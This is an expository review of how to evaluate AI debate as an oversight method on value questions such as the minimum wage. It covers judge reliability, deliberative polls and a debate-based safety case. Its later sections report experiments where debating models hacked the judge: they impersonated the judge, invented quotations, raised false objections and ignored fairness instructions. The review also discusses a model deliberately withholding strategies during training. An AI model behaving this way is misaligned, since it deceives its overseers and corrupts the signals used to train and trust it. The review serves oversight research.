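A win rate measures how often a debater or a side persuades a particular judge. It can reveal that one debater is more skilled or that the judge favours one side, but it rises whether a debater finds better arguments or better tricks. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model without a critic in their mathematics experiment, its accuracy against the answer key peaked and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. A team without the answer key would have seen steady progress and would not have known when to stop training.

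Asking judges whether they noticed any tricks is a weak safeguard. In the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, only about 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could identify which side had used the manipulative style. They sided with the manipulative debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the style may have helped them resist it.

### Changing the order and exchanging the sides

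Researchers can change the order of the speeches or have the debaters exchange sides, then count how many verdicts switch from one position to the other.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four model judges on pairs of responses for which a benchmark recorded the better one. When a judge gave the same verdict with the responses shown in both orders, its original verdict matched the benchmark on 60% to 69% of pairs. When the verdict changed, the original matched on only 47% to 51%, which is about chance. Reversals are therefore a useful warning, but three or four in every ten stable verdicts were still wrong.

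Order does not cause every reversal. Suppose an undecided judge favours a higher minimum wage with probability $p$ on each reading, whichever speech comes first. The verdicts from two readings will then differ with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 32% when $p = 0.8$. To isolate the effect of order, the team needs a comparison group that reads the speeches twice in the same order.

Exchanging the sides shows how far the verdict depends on who is arguing. Suttle and Lillis measured this in their legal experiment by randomly assigning pairs of model advocates to the two parties in each appeal. If the advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the $n$ trials between them, the judge's persuadability is

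$$\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

This measure is 0 if each advocate wins half the trials and 0.25 if one of them wins 75%. Across 20 versions of the judge, its average over all pairs of advocates ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of trials on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of trials with the least persuadable judge and over 90% with the most persuadable.

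A low figure can mean that the judge decides cases on their merits, but it can also mean that the judge picks at random or always sides with whoever comes first, since both of these also give each advocate about half the wins. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to separate these explanations and found signs that some of the less persuadable models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

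A judge with a firm prior view will also pass both tests. Reversing the question can at least expose a model's bias towards "yes" or "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates this bias from the effects of an option's position and label.

### Asking the same judge again

If a debate helped someone reach a considered view, they should usually give the same verdict a week later. But people are fairly consistent even without a debate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. They changed the characters' names the second time to make participants less likely to remember their answers. About half the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. So if 86% of a debate's judges stand by their verdict after a week, the debate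 may have added nothing to their consistency.

A judge may change a verdict after thinking of a better reason, so a change is not always a fault. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested for this by asking 241 of the participants a third time. Answers changed for good reasons should last, but a participant who had reversed a rating once had about five times the odds of doing so again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals.

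Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability when 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. People whose choices depended on more of the patients' features were also less consistent.

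Consistency can be a misleading measure of success. A person who ranks patients only by how long they have waited will find every case easy and rarely change their answer. If a debate persuades that person to consider each patient's age and children as well, their judgement may improve while their consistency falls. A debate could also score well on consistency by giving every judge a simple slogan.

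### Judges who start on opposite sides

Suppose a team groups its judges by whether they initially support or oppose a higher minimum wage. After the debate, the team calculates the share of each group in favour. A smaller gap between these shares may mean that the debate provided reasons both groups could accept.

Before the debate the gap is 100 percentage points by definition, but it would shrink even without a debate. If 14% of each group changed sides at random, as in the dilemma experiment, 86% of the original supporters and 14% of the original opponents would be in favour the second time, a gap of 72 points. The team should therefore compare the gap after a debate with the gap in a control group.

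The groups can also reach agreement for bad reasons. If one debater invents a study showing that higher wages create jobs and the other fails to challenge it, supporters and opponents may both believe it. Models can persuade people of false conspiracy theories, so agreement between former opponents does not rule out that both were misled.

A lasting gap is not necessarily a failure either, because people can agree about the effects of an increase and still disagree about whether it is worth making.

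### Further argument

A debate covers only a small part of what the two sides could say. To test whether what was left out matters, researchers can show the judge a new argument for the losing side, written by someone who took no part in the debate, and record whether the verdict changes. If many verdicts change, the debates probably ended too early or left out something important.

Judges may keep their verdict after reading a new argument because the debate was thorough, the new argument was weak, or they had stopped paying attention. It could help to compare judges who read a new argument for the winning side with judges who read one for the losing side. If the first group becomes much more confident and the second is unaffected, the judges are probably not weighing the two arguments fairly.

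Verdicts can also stay the same after further argument without being more accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on experiments with programming and logic problems, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left the judge's performance essentially unchanged. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, however, an extra round helped when the judge was weaker. Without that round, the model learned to exploit the weaker judge sooner. The value of another round therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a team should test it with its own judges.

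### Knowledge and the case for the losing side

In a knowledge test, judges answer factual questions related to the debate, such as how many workers earn less than the proposed minimum wage. Knowledge gain is how much their scores rise compared with a control group. Unlike the verdict, these answers can be checked against an answer key, so the measure can distinguish a debate that informed judges from one that only impressed them.

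The gain can still be lopsided. Judges might learn five true facts about low pay and none about job losses, then score well on a test that covers only pay. If each side chooses half of the questions, the test will expose that gap, but it will not show whether the debaters steered how judges interpreted the facts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an exchange may verify the right claim while leading the judge to a strategically chosen reading of the evidence. For example, a debater can describe the same loss as "40,000 jobs" or "0.1% of jobs".

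People may also learn facts without using them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a study of discussions between AI agents, reproduces a survey in which each agent rates its agreement with a list of considerations and ranks the policy options, both before and after a discussion. A team could give human judges a similar survey to check whether those who change their preferred policy also change which reasons they accept. The second survey shows the agents their earlier answers, which may encourage them to stay consistent, so a team might prefer to leave those answers out for human judges.

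The team can also ask each judge to write the best case for the side that lost. People who support that side then rate whether the statement represents their view, without knowing whether a judge or a fellow supporter wrote it. A judge who writes "opponents don't care about the poor" has not understood the opposing case, even if the verdict is right.

This test depends on what the judge heard. If the losing debater never mentioned small businesses, an accurate summary of that debater's case will leave them out too. A skilled writer can also restate an argument without having given it any weight. This makes the test a poor fit for model judges, which can summarise almost anything.

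### Agreement with experts

A panel of experts can help check whether a verdict overlooks something specialists consider obvious. Researchers might ask economists about a policy question, or doctors and ethicists about a medical dilemma. They then measure the share of debates in which the judge agrees with the panel.

On questions that divide experts, like the appeals in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the majority opinion does not establish which answer is right. If three experts split two to one on every question, even a judge who always sides with the majority will agree with only 67% of the individual experts, while a coin toss will agree with 50% on average. The narrow gap makes it hard to distinguish a good judge from a bad one by their agreement with experts.

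A team could keep only the questions on which the experts agree, but it would then probably discard those that most need debate. A debate could also reach the same answer as a unanimous panel because the debaters repeat the profession's conventional view. Economists may know more than other people about how wages affect employment, but this does not give them special authority on how much inequality is fair.

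### Similar questions with an answer key

The most direct way to find out whether judges make mistakes is to test them on questions with known answers. If researchers use the same judges, debaters and format, they can check whether the judges favor long speeches or confident claims too much before moving on to value questions.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking, on each new kind of question, that the critic is still better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge verifies the criticism instead of believing it outright. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether a method beats simply accepting the model's answer, and whether it still works as the questions get harder and the models more capable.

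Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. In the detective experiment, people who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations. A format that draws attention to physical evidence might therefore improve verdicts about crimes. It is much less clear what judges should look for when deciding whether a wage is fair, so a format could lead them to the right verdict in 90% of detective stories without helping them judge wages.

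The team can narrow this gap by choosing factual questions that arise within the policy debate, such as whether a particular wage increase reduced restaurant employment. It would then know whether judges got the relevant facts right, but not whether they weighed those facts well.

### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

Researchers could also compare changes of opinion with those produced by a process that people already consider fair, such as a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about several policies. The citizens then receive balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and take the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

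*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls as a standard for conversations with AI. The polls took place in the United States between 2019 and 2023 and had 393 to 962 participants each. The researchers selected 65 proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed since the polls.

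*DeliberationBench* then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest chatted about travel as an active control group. According to the paper's supplement, the models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or developer, so they were not asked to persuade. The study encouraged participants to use the chatbot to explore their own views. These conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

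Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the general political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

The researchers compared these changes with the polls by calculating the average change for each proposal, so that rises and falls could cancel out. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the AI conversations too. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals ($p = 0.02$) and the chatbot proposals ($p = 0.01$), but not in the control group ($p = 0.46$ and $0.26$).

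Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the similarity came from discussing the issue rather than just from talking to an AI system. This is plausible, but comparing a significant result with a non-significant one does not test whether the two differ. The control group was also a third as large as the discussion group, which made its averages noisier and an association harder to detect.

The association is also a poor measure of how large the changes are. If opinion on three proposals moved by 1, −1 and 0.5 points in a poll and by 3, −3 and 1.5 points in AI conversations, the correlation would be perfect even though the AI moved opinion three times as far.

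The polls and the conversations differed in how they affected disagreement:

| Measure | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the standard deviation of opinions, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Change in the standard deviation of opinions, chatbot proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Opinions were more spread out after the AI conversations. The increase was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier answers ($p < 0.01$) but not compared with the control group ($p = 0.07$), so it may have happened partly because people answered the questions twice. The change in the partisan gap was indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together as the polls had, but it is uncertain whether they pushed them further apart.

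Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed too readily with whoever they were talking to, whereas people in a deliberative poll meet others who disagree with them. They did not test this explanation. An AI debate would show every judge an opposing case, so it might reduce disagreement more than these conversations did. Running debates on the same 65 proposals could test this.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, but participants rated them quite differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most questions. As with moral advice, these ratings poorly predicted how much each model influenced opinion.

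#### For and against a procedural standard

The argument for using deliberative polls is that people can agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on the result. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax will disagree about which way a chatbot should move public opinion, but they might both accept that citizens should hear balanced information, meet people who disagree with them and question experts from each side. Hewitt and colleagues add that participants in such polls gain knowledge, and that those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise as their own.

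People can still dispute some choices in the procedure, such as what goes into the briefing material and which experts to invite. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit every moral tradition. Their participants were all American. Polls also go out of date, and more than half of the proposals were about chatbots, where both the facts and public opinion change quickly.

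A more basic objection is that matching the poll is not always good. An AI system might move opinion in the opposite direction by giving people accurate information that the briefing left out. The system would then score worse on the benchmark, even if the conversation was better than the poll. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case instead of treating them as errors.

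They also warn against using the benchmark as a training target, because similar changes of opinion do not show that people changed their minds in similar ways. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for reproducing the polls' results, and support for a tax credit had risen by half a point among citizens who questioned economists. The model could earn the reward by frightening people into the same increase in support, so the developer would no longer have reason to trust its higher score.

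### When the measures disagree

Suppose a team tests two debate protocols, A and B, on whether to raise the minimum wage. Each protocol has 200 judges, half of whom initially support an increase and half of whom oppose it. Two weeks after giving a verdict, the judges read the same speeches in the opposite order and give a second verdict.

| Result | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial supporters in favour after the debate | 80% | 85% |
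| Initial opponents in favour after the debate | 78% | 30% |
| Gap between the groups | 2 points | 55 points |
| Verdicts reversed after the change of order | 30% | 5% |
| Reversals if every reading were an independent random choice | 33% | 34% |

The last row applies the formula $2p(1-p)$ to each group and averages the results.

Protocol A seems to have almost completely overcome people's prior attitudes, but the debate may have replaced two firm opinions with a shared inclination. The reversal rate is close to what the team would see if every judge had finished the debate undecided and picked "raise it" with a probability of about 80% on each reading.

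Alternatively, some judges may have followed whoever spoke last. If the debater arguing for the increase spoke last the first time, and every reversal was from "for" to "against", support would fall from 79% to 49% after the change of order. If equal numbers reversed in each direction, support would stay at 79%. The reversal rate is 30% in both cases, so the team also has to report the direction of the reversals.

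The judges in protocol B were much more consistent, but their verdicts depended heavily on what they already believed. The debate seems to have had some effect on the opponents, since 30% of them ended up in favour, whereas about 14% would have done so if they had changed sides only as often as people did in the dilemma experiment. The supporters changed sides no more often than people did in that experiment. A reversal rate of 5% is also suspiciously low for two readings two weeks apart, so some judges may have remembered their first verdict.

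The remaining gap in protocol B could reflect different values that no debate should be expected to remove, or opponents who ignored good arguments, and the percentages can't be used to tell which.

Neither set of results shows which protocol produced better verdicts. Overall, 79% of judges favoured raising the minimum wage under protocol A, compared with 57.5% under protocol B. Protocol A led more judges to the right answer if the increase is the better policy, but misled more of them if it is the worse one. The team would need to know which policy is better before it could use these results to choose a protocol.

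Combining the measures into one score does not settle which protocol is better, because the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose the team defines agreement as 100 minus the gap, and stability as 100 minus the percentage of reversals. Protocol A scores 98 for agreement and 70 for stability, while B scores 45 and 95. With equal weights, A scores higher, 84 to 70. If stability gets three-quarters of the weight, B scores higher, 82.5 to 77. A team that chooses the weights after seeing these results can make either protocol score higher.

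### A minimum set of results to report

A team can avoid this by deciding beforehand what it will measure and how it will interpret the results. The table lists the minimum readers need to assess a debate experiment on a value question.

| Result to report | Decision to make before seeing the data |
|---|---|
| Judges' opinions, certainty and trust in the AI before the debate | Who counts as a supporter, an opponent or undecided |
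| Verdicts for each of these groups, compared with a control group | The smallest difference that matters |
| Win rate for each debater on each side | How much side asymmetry is acceptable |
| Reversals after changing the order and after exchanging sides, with their direction | How many more reversals are acceptable than on two identical readings |
| Verdicts after a delay | The length of the delay |
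| Verdicts after a further argument for the losing side | Who writes the argument, and its length |
| Scores on a balanced knowledge test | The questions and their correct answers |
| Accuracy and calibration on similar questions with an answer key | Which questions count as similar, and how accurate people are if they just accept one model's answer |

Expert panels and restatements of the losing case are useful, but they require more people and money. Every team can afford to publish the full debates, so that readers can look for invented evidence themselves.

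The team should register this plan publicly and name one result as the main test. Liu and colleagues did so for the detective experiment, and later listed their departures from the plan. Their main test combined the four manipulative styles and gave a statistically significant result, but the separate estimates for each style, from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, were not significant. Without a plan, readers could not tell whether the researchers had combined the styles only after seeing that the separate results were not significant. Hewitt and colleagues say they had not planned their analysis of the partisan gap, so readers should treat it more cautiously than the main comparison.

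The team should also specify in the plan which results would count against the debate format. For example, it could reject any format in which the share of verdicts reversed is at least 5 percentage points higher after changing the order than after a second reading in the same order, even if supporters and opponents closely agree at the end.

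## What the findings imply for debate as a way to oversee AI

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to give better answers about the minimum wage. Two copies of the model argue over a proposed answer, a judge picks a winner, and the developer trains the model to give answers that win. The developer might also use the verdicts to decide whether a new model is ready for release. For either use, the verdicts have to be evidence of something the developer wants, and they have to remain good evidence once the model is learning how to win.

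### What a verdict could be evidence of

On a factual question, the judge's verdict can be evidence of the correct answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Debates on value questions need a different measure of success, and there are at least three candidates.

One is the judge's considered view, meaning what the judge would think after hearing the relevant arguments and having time to reflect. The evidence here is indirect and not encouraging. Most of the opinion change in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had disappeared 5 to 10 months later, so an opinion given minutes after an argument is a poor guide to what the same person will think later. Some of that fading may just be forgetting, and the participants heard only one side. Carro and colleagues staged debates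 on moral questions in 2025, but a model judged them, so the results aren't evidence about any person's considered view. A direct test would compare people's verdicts on AI debates with the views they reach after weeks of reading and discussion.

Debate verdicts could also be checked against the public's informed view, which deliberative polls try to measure. In *DeliberationBench*, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after AI conversations as it did in the polls. But the models in those conversations were not arguing for a side, and nobody has shown that debate verdicts also follow the polls.

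The developer could also look for agreement across groups, such as an answer that both supporters and opponents of an increase accept after the debate. But people on opposite sides mostly move in the same direction when they hear evidence, so they stay about as far apart. Debate may therefore produce this kind of agreement mainly where the groups were already close.

These targets can conflict. A restaurant owner might oppose the increase after long reflection, while a representative group of citizens supports it after hearing from economists, and no answer matches both views. The developer has to choose a target before training, because the debates can't show which one is right.

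### Whether a skilled opponent cancels a skilled persuader

AI systems persuade people better than elite human debaters do, which is a reason to worry about any judge who listens to one. Debate's answer is to supply an equally skilled opponent. A simple model shows what this can achieve. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks the side in favour of an increase, and suppose that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = m + (s_1 - s_2) + b.$$

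Here $m$ is how strongly the merits, as they come out in the debate, favour that side, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two debaters' persuasive skills, and $b$ is the judge's tilt, meaning any pull towards one side regardless of merit. If the debaters are equally skilled, their skills cancel out, leaving only $m$ and $b$. If the merits are even and $b = 0.2$, the side the judge tilts towards wins 55% of debates. With the same tilt, that side still wins 52% when the merits slightly favour its opponent ($m = -0.12$).

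Even when the debaters' skills cancel out, the exchange must therefore still bring out the merits strongly enough to outweigh the tilt, which depends on replies that expose bad arguments. One-sided experiments found no consistent advantage for the truth, but they could not test the effect of replies because they included none. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* states that stronger debaters should produce better verdicts as long as their ability to refute arguments grows along with their ability to make them.

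Making the debaters equal is also hard. Two copies of the same model have the same general ability, but the model may argue one side of a particular question better than the other. Some differences in information are acceptable. In the COVID-19 debates, the debater with the correct answer had better sources, which helped the judge and is part of what "merit" means on a factual question. It would be a problem, though, if one debater cited material that the other could not check, or if only one knew the judge's politics and could appeal to them.

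Equal length limits stop a debater from winning by writing more, but a misleading claim usually takes fewer words to make than to refute. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limits in their mathematics experiment could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Speed matters most in live conversation, where the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared once the AI had to respond more slowly and briefly. It matters less in written debate, where the judge mainly needs enough time to read.

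Even equally matched debaters can fail to expose a flaw in an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. In earlier formats, a debater who could not identify the error would lose. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) therefore proposes a format in which one debater divides its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true.

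Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater in this format might define a term differently in different parts of its case, and that a judge who sees only one part may not notice. This could matter a great deal for moral questions. For example, "fair" could mean "agreed to by both parties" in one claim about wages and "enough to live on" in another.

Models may not need to argue against each other if both are trying to help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. Weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with debate. But the study assumes that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, while debate is meant to work even when they do not. On a value question, two models with similar training might also agree quickly because they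 share a bias.

### More judges with the same tilt

A developer might hope to remove a judge's tilt by using many judges. This does not work if they all lean the same way. Suppose one side wins 55% of debates regardless of merit, and 101 judges vote independently. The probability that the majority picks that side is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.55^k\,0.45^{101-k} \approx 0.84.$$

| Number of judges | Probability that the majority picks the favoured side |
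|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

When the other side has the better case, a single judge gets the answer right 45% of the time, but the panel of 101 judges gets it right only 16% of the time. The panel looks more trustworthy, though, because repeating its vote usually gives the same result.

If the tilt outweighs the merits, a larger panel is more likely to pick the weaker case. In the earlier example, where the weaker case wins 52% of debates, a majority of 101 judges picks it about 66% of the time. Adding judges would help if the merits were strong enough to bring the 52% below 50%.

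Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on each answer and used the average as the reward. Averaging made the reward less noisy but could not remove the judge's bias toward long answers. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training and worry about systematic ones.

Judges who lean in opposite directions are more useful. Suppose about half of the 101 judges lean towards the increase by 0.2 and the rest lean equally against it. If the merits are again slightly against the increase, the majority picks the better case about 73% of the time, compared with 34% when every judge leaned towards the increase. But the developer has to know which way the judges lean, and the judges may all share some mistakes.

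According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows theoretically that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues' own panels used identical models, and majority voting preserved a mistaken belief when most of the judges had been told to hold it.

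The researchers assigned the statements that debaters defended before these panels. A debater trained to win could instead look for claims that every juror gets wrong. A panel's average accuracy on ordinary claims therefore overstates how well it would do against such a debater. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not test this worst case.

### Training models to win debates

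In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, judge hacking spread quickly when there was no critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, the solving model was impersonating the judge or another participant in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less. With a critic, the solving model did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

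The critic raised peak accuracy modestly, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a model rewarded directly for matching the answer key. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

The critic largely stopped following instructions to be fair as training went on. One version was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only important errors. At first it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

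The reward also taught a solver to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. The solver became about as accurate as an ordinary one, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is encouraging for mathematics, but on a moral question the easiest way to win might be to flatter the judge's existing values, and the same training would then reinforce flattery.

A critic may also be able to identify the right answer but have difficulty persuading a judge to accept it. The researchers rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly and another for persuading the judge of the correct classification. The first learned the task well, while the second made slow progress.

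Kenton and colleagues describe another case of judge hacking, in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the task was too easy for the model at the start, so it had less to learn about solving or criticising.

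Solutions can improve even while verdicts get worse. Suppose false objections cut the judge's acceptance rate for correct solutions to 40%, while its rate for wrong ones is 10%. The judge rejects most correct work, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The verdicts could therefore remain useful for training while being too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

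Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same pressures in 2026 without training a model. The group generated many answers to 28 programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzle questions, then selected the ones the judge rated highest. On the programming and formal mathematics questions, stronger selection made the answers more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this effect, but selecting the critic's most effective objections added no significant benefit.

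That seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The difference may come from how strongly the solver was optimized to win. Selecting from existing answers can find weaknesses in a critic, but a long training run lets the solver learn new ways to exploit them, so the critic may need training too.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether verdicts could serve as a reward but did not train on them. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful because accepting a wrong solution would reward the model for bad reasoning. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and reports that the benefit appears only when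 the judge is above a certain level of capability.

All of these experiments used questions with an answer key. The training method itself does not need one, and Kenton and colleagues used theirs only to measure progress and to train the comparison model. A developer could run the same procedure on moral questions, but would have no accuracy curve to show whether the model was learning to answer well or to win. A model judge's approval is a poor substitute, since Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge's verdict on an answer it is shown does not reliably track correctness.

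### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to base one on debate. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. Debate training is meant to make the system honest, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers.

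Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low once the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail if the system deliberately avoids trying some winning strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. For instance, the system might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how to rule this out.

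The second claim depends on the judges. Because nobody can check the system's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. This procedure would take far too much work to run, but a good debate should reach the same answer by following a single path through those arguments. The comparison helps only if the full procedure would usually reach the truth, which requires that people not keep making the same mistakes. One suggestion is to let debaters block types of claims that people are known to misjudge.

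Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic human bias on technical research questions. This limits how far the sketch can be cited in support of debate on ethics or policy. Value questions have no agreed set of errors, so the second claim has no error rate to limit. People would also disagree about which claims to block as biased. An economist might want to block emotional stories about individual workers, while a campaigner might consider them the most relevant evidence.

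The sketch is not yet a working safety case, even within its narrower domain. Buhl and colleagues present it as a way to identify the missing research, and they do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument based on it.

### Should debate extend to value questions?

Supporters of debate can compare it with the way developers already train models on moral and political answers, using ratings from people or other models. Those ratings can't be checked against an answer key either, and the rater usually sees no opposing case. Kenton and colleagues include value judgements among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed. Even an imperfect critic might point out that an answer ignores workers who could lose their jobs.

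Sceptics can accept all of this and still object to using the verdict as a reward. A critic that points out a neglected group is useful to a reader who can ignore bad objections. But rewarding the critic for winning gives it an incentive to exaggerate, and the mathematics experiment shows that instructions to be fair may not prevent this.

Supporters can also argue that debate does not require moral truths to exist. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat certain human judgements as defining the correct answer. By the same reasoning, the right answer to a value question could be whatever suitable people would conclude after considering every argument. Debate would then be a way to predict that conclusion with less work, and success would mean matching the result of the imaginary procedure in the safety case.

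Different groups that could each be called "suitable" judges might consider every argument and still disagree, so the developer's choice of judges would partly decide the answer. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists plural and contested values among the main obstacles to human supervision of AI, alongside biased judgement and limited attention. Defining success this way also does not protect judges from manipulation, because a misleading debate may lead them to a different conclusion than a complete one would.

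The sceptics' best argument is that debate worked elsewhere because judges could check a critic's claims, which value questions don't allow. If a critic says a line of algebra is wrong, for example, a judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a model judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk. Arcadia Alignment is similarly concerned that models' persuasiveness will improve faster than their accuracy on questions whose answers are hard to verify.

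Supporters of debate can partly answer this objection by pointing out that judges can check many things in a moral argument, such as factual claims, contradictions, and principles the speaker would not apply to other cases. If someone says it is always wrong to interfere with a voluntary agreement, an opponent can ask about child labour. Debate could remove many bad arguments this way, but it could not show how much weight to give the good ones that remain.

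The evidence therefore supports using debate to find objections more than it supports rewarding models for winning. A developer could show both sides' arguments to the people who must decide on a policy, check the factual claims separately, and leave the final judgment to those people. This would lose much of the speed that makes debate attractive for training, but it would avoid training a small bias among the judges into the model.

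Researchers could test whether that caution is necessary by training two versions of a model on value questions, one with a critic and one without, using judges from opposing political groups. Other members of those groups, who took no part in the training, would study the same questions for several weeks with balanced briefings and then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model gave which. If these participants in both groups preferred the answers from the model trained with a critic, debate would have taught the model to give answers that people favor after reflection, whereas if only the original judges preferred them, it would have taught the model how to win over those judges.
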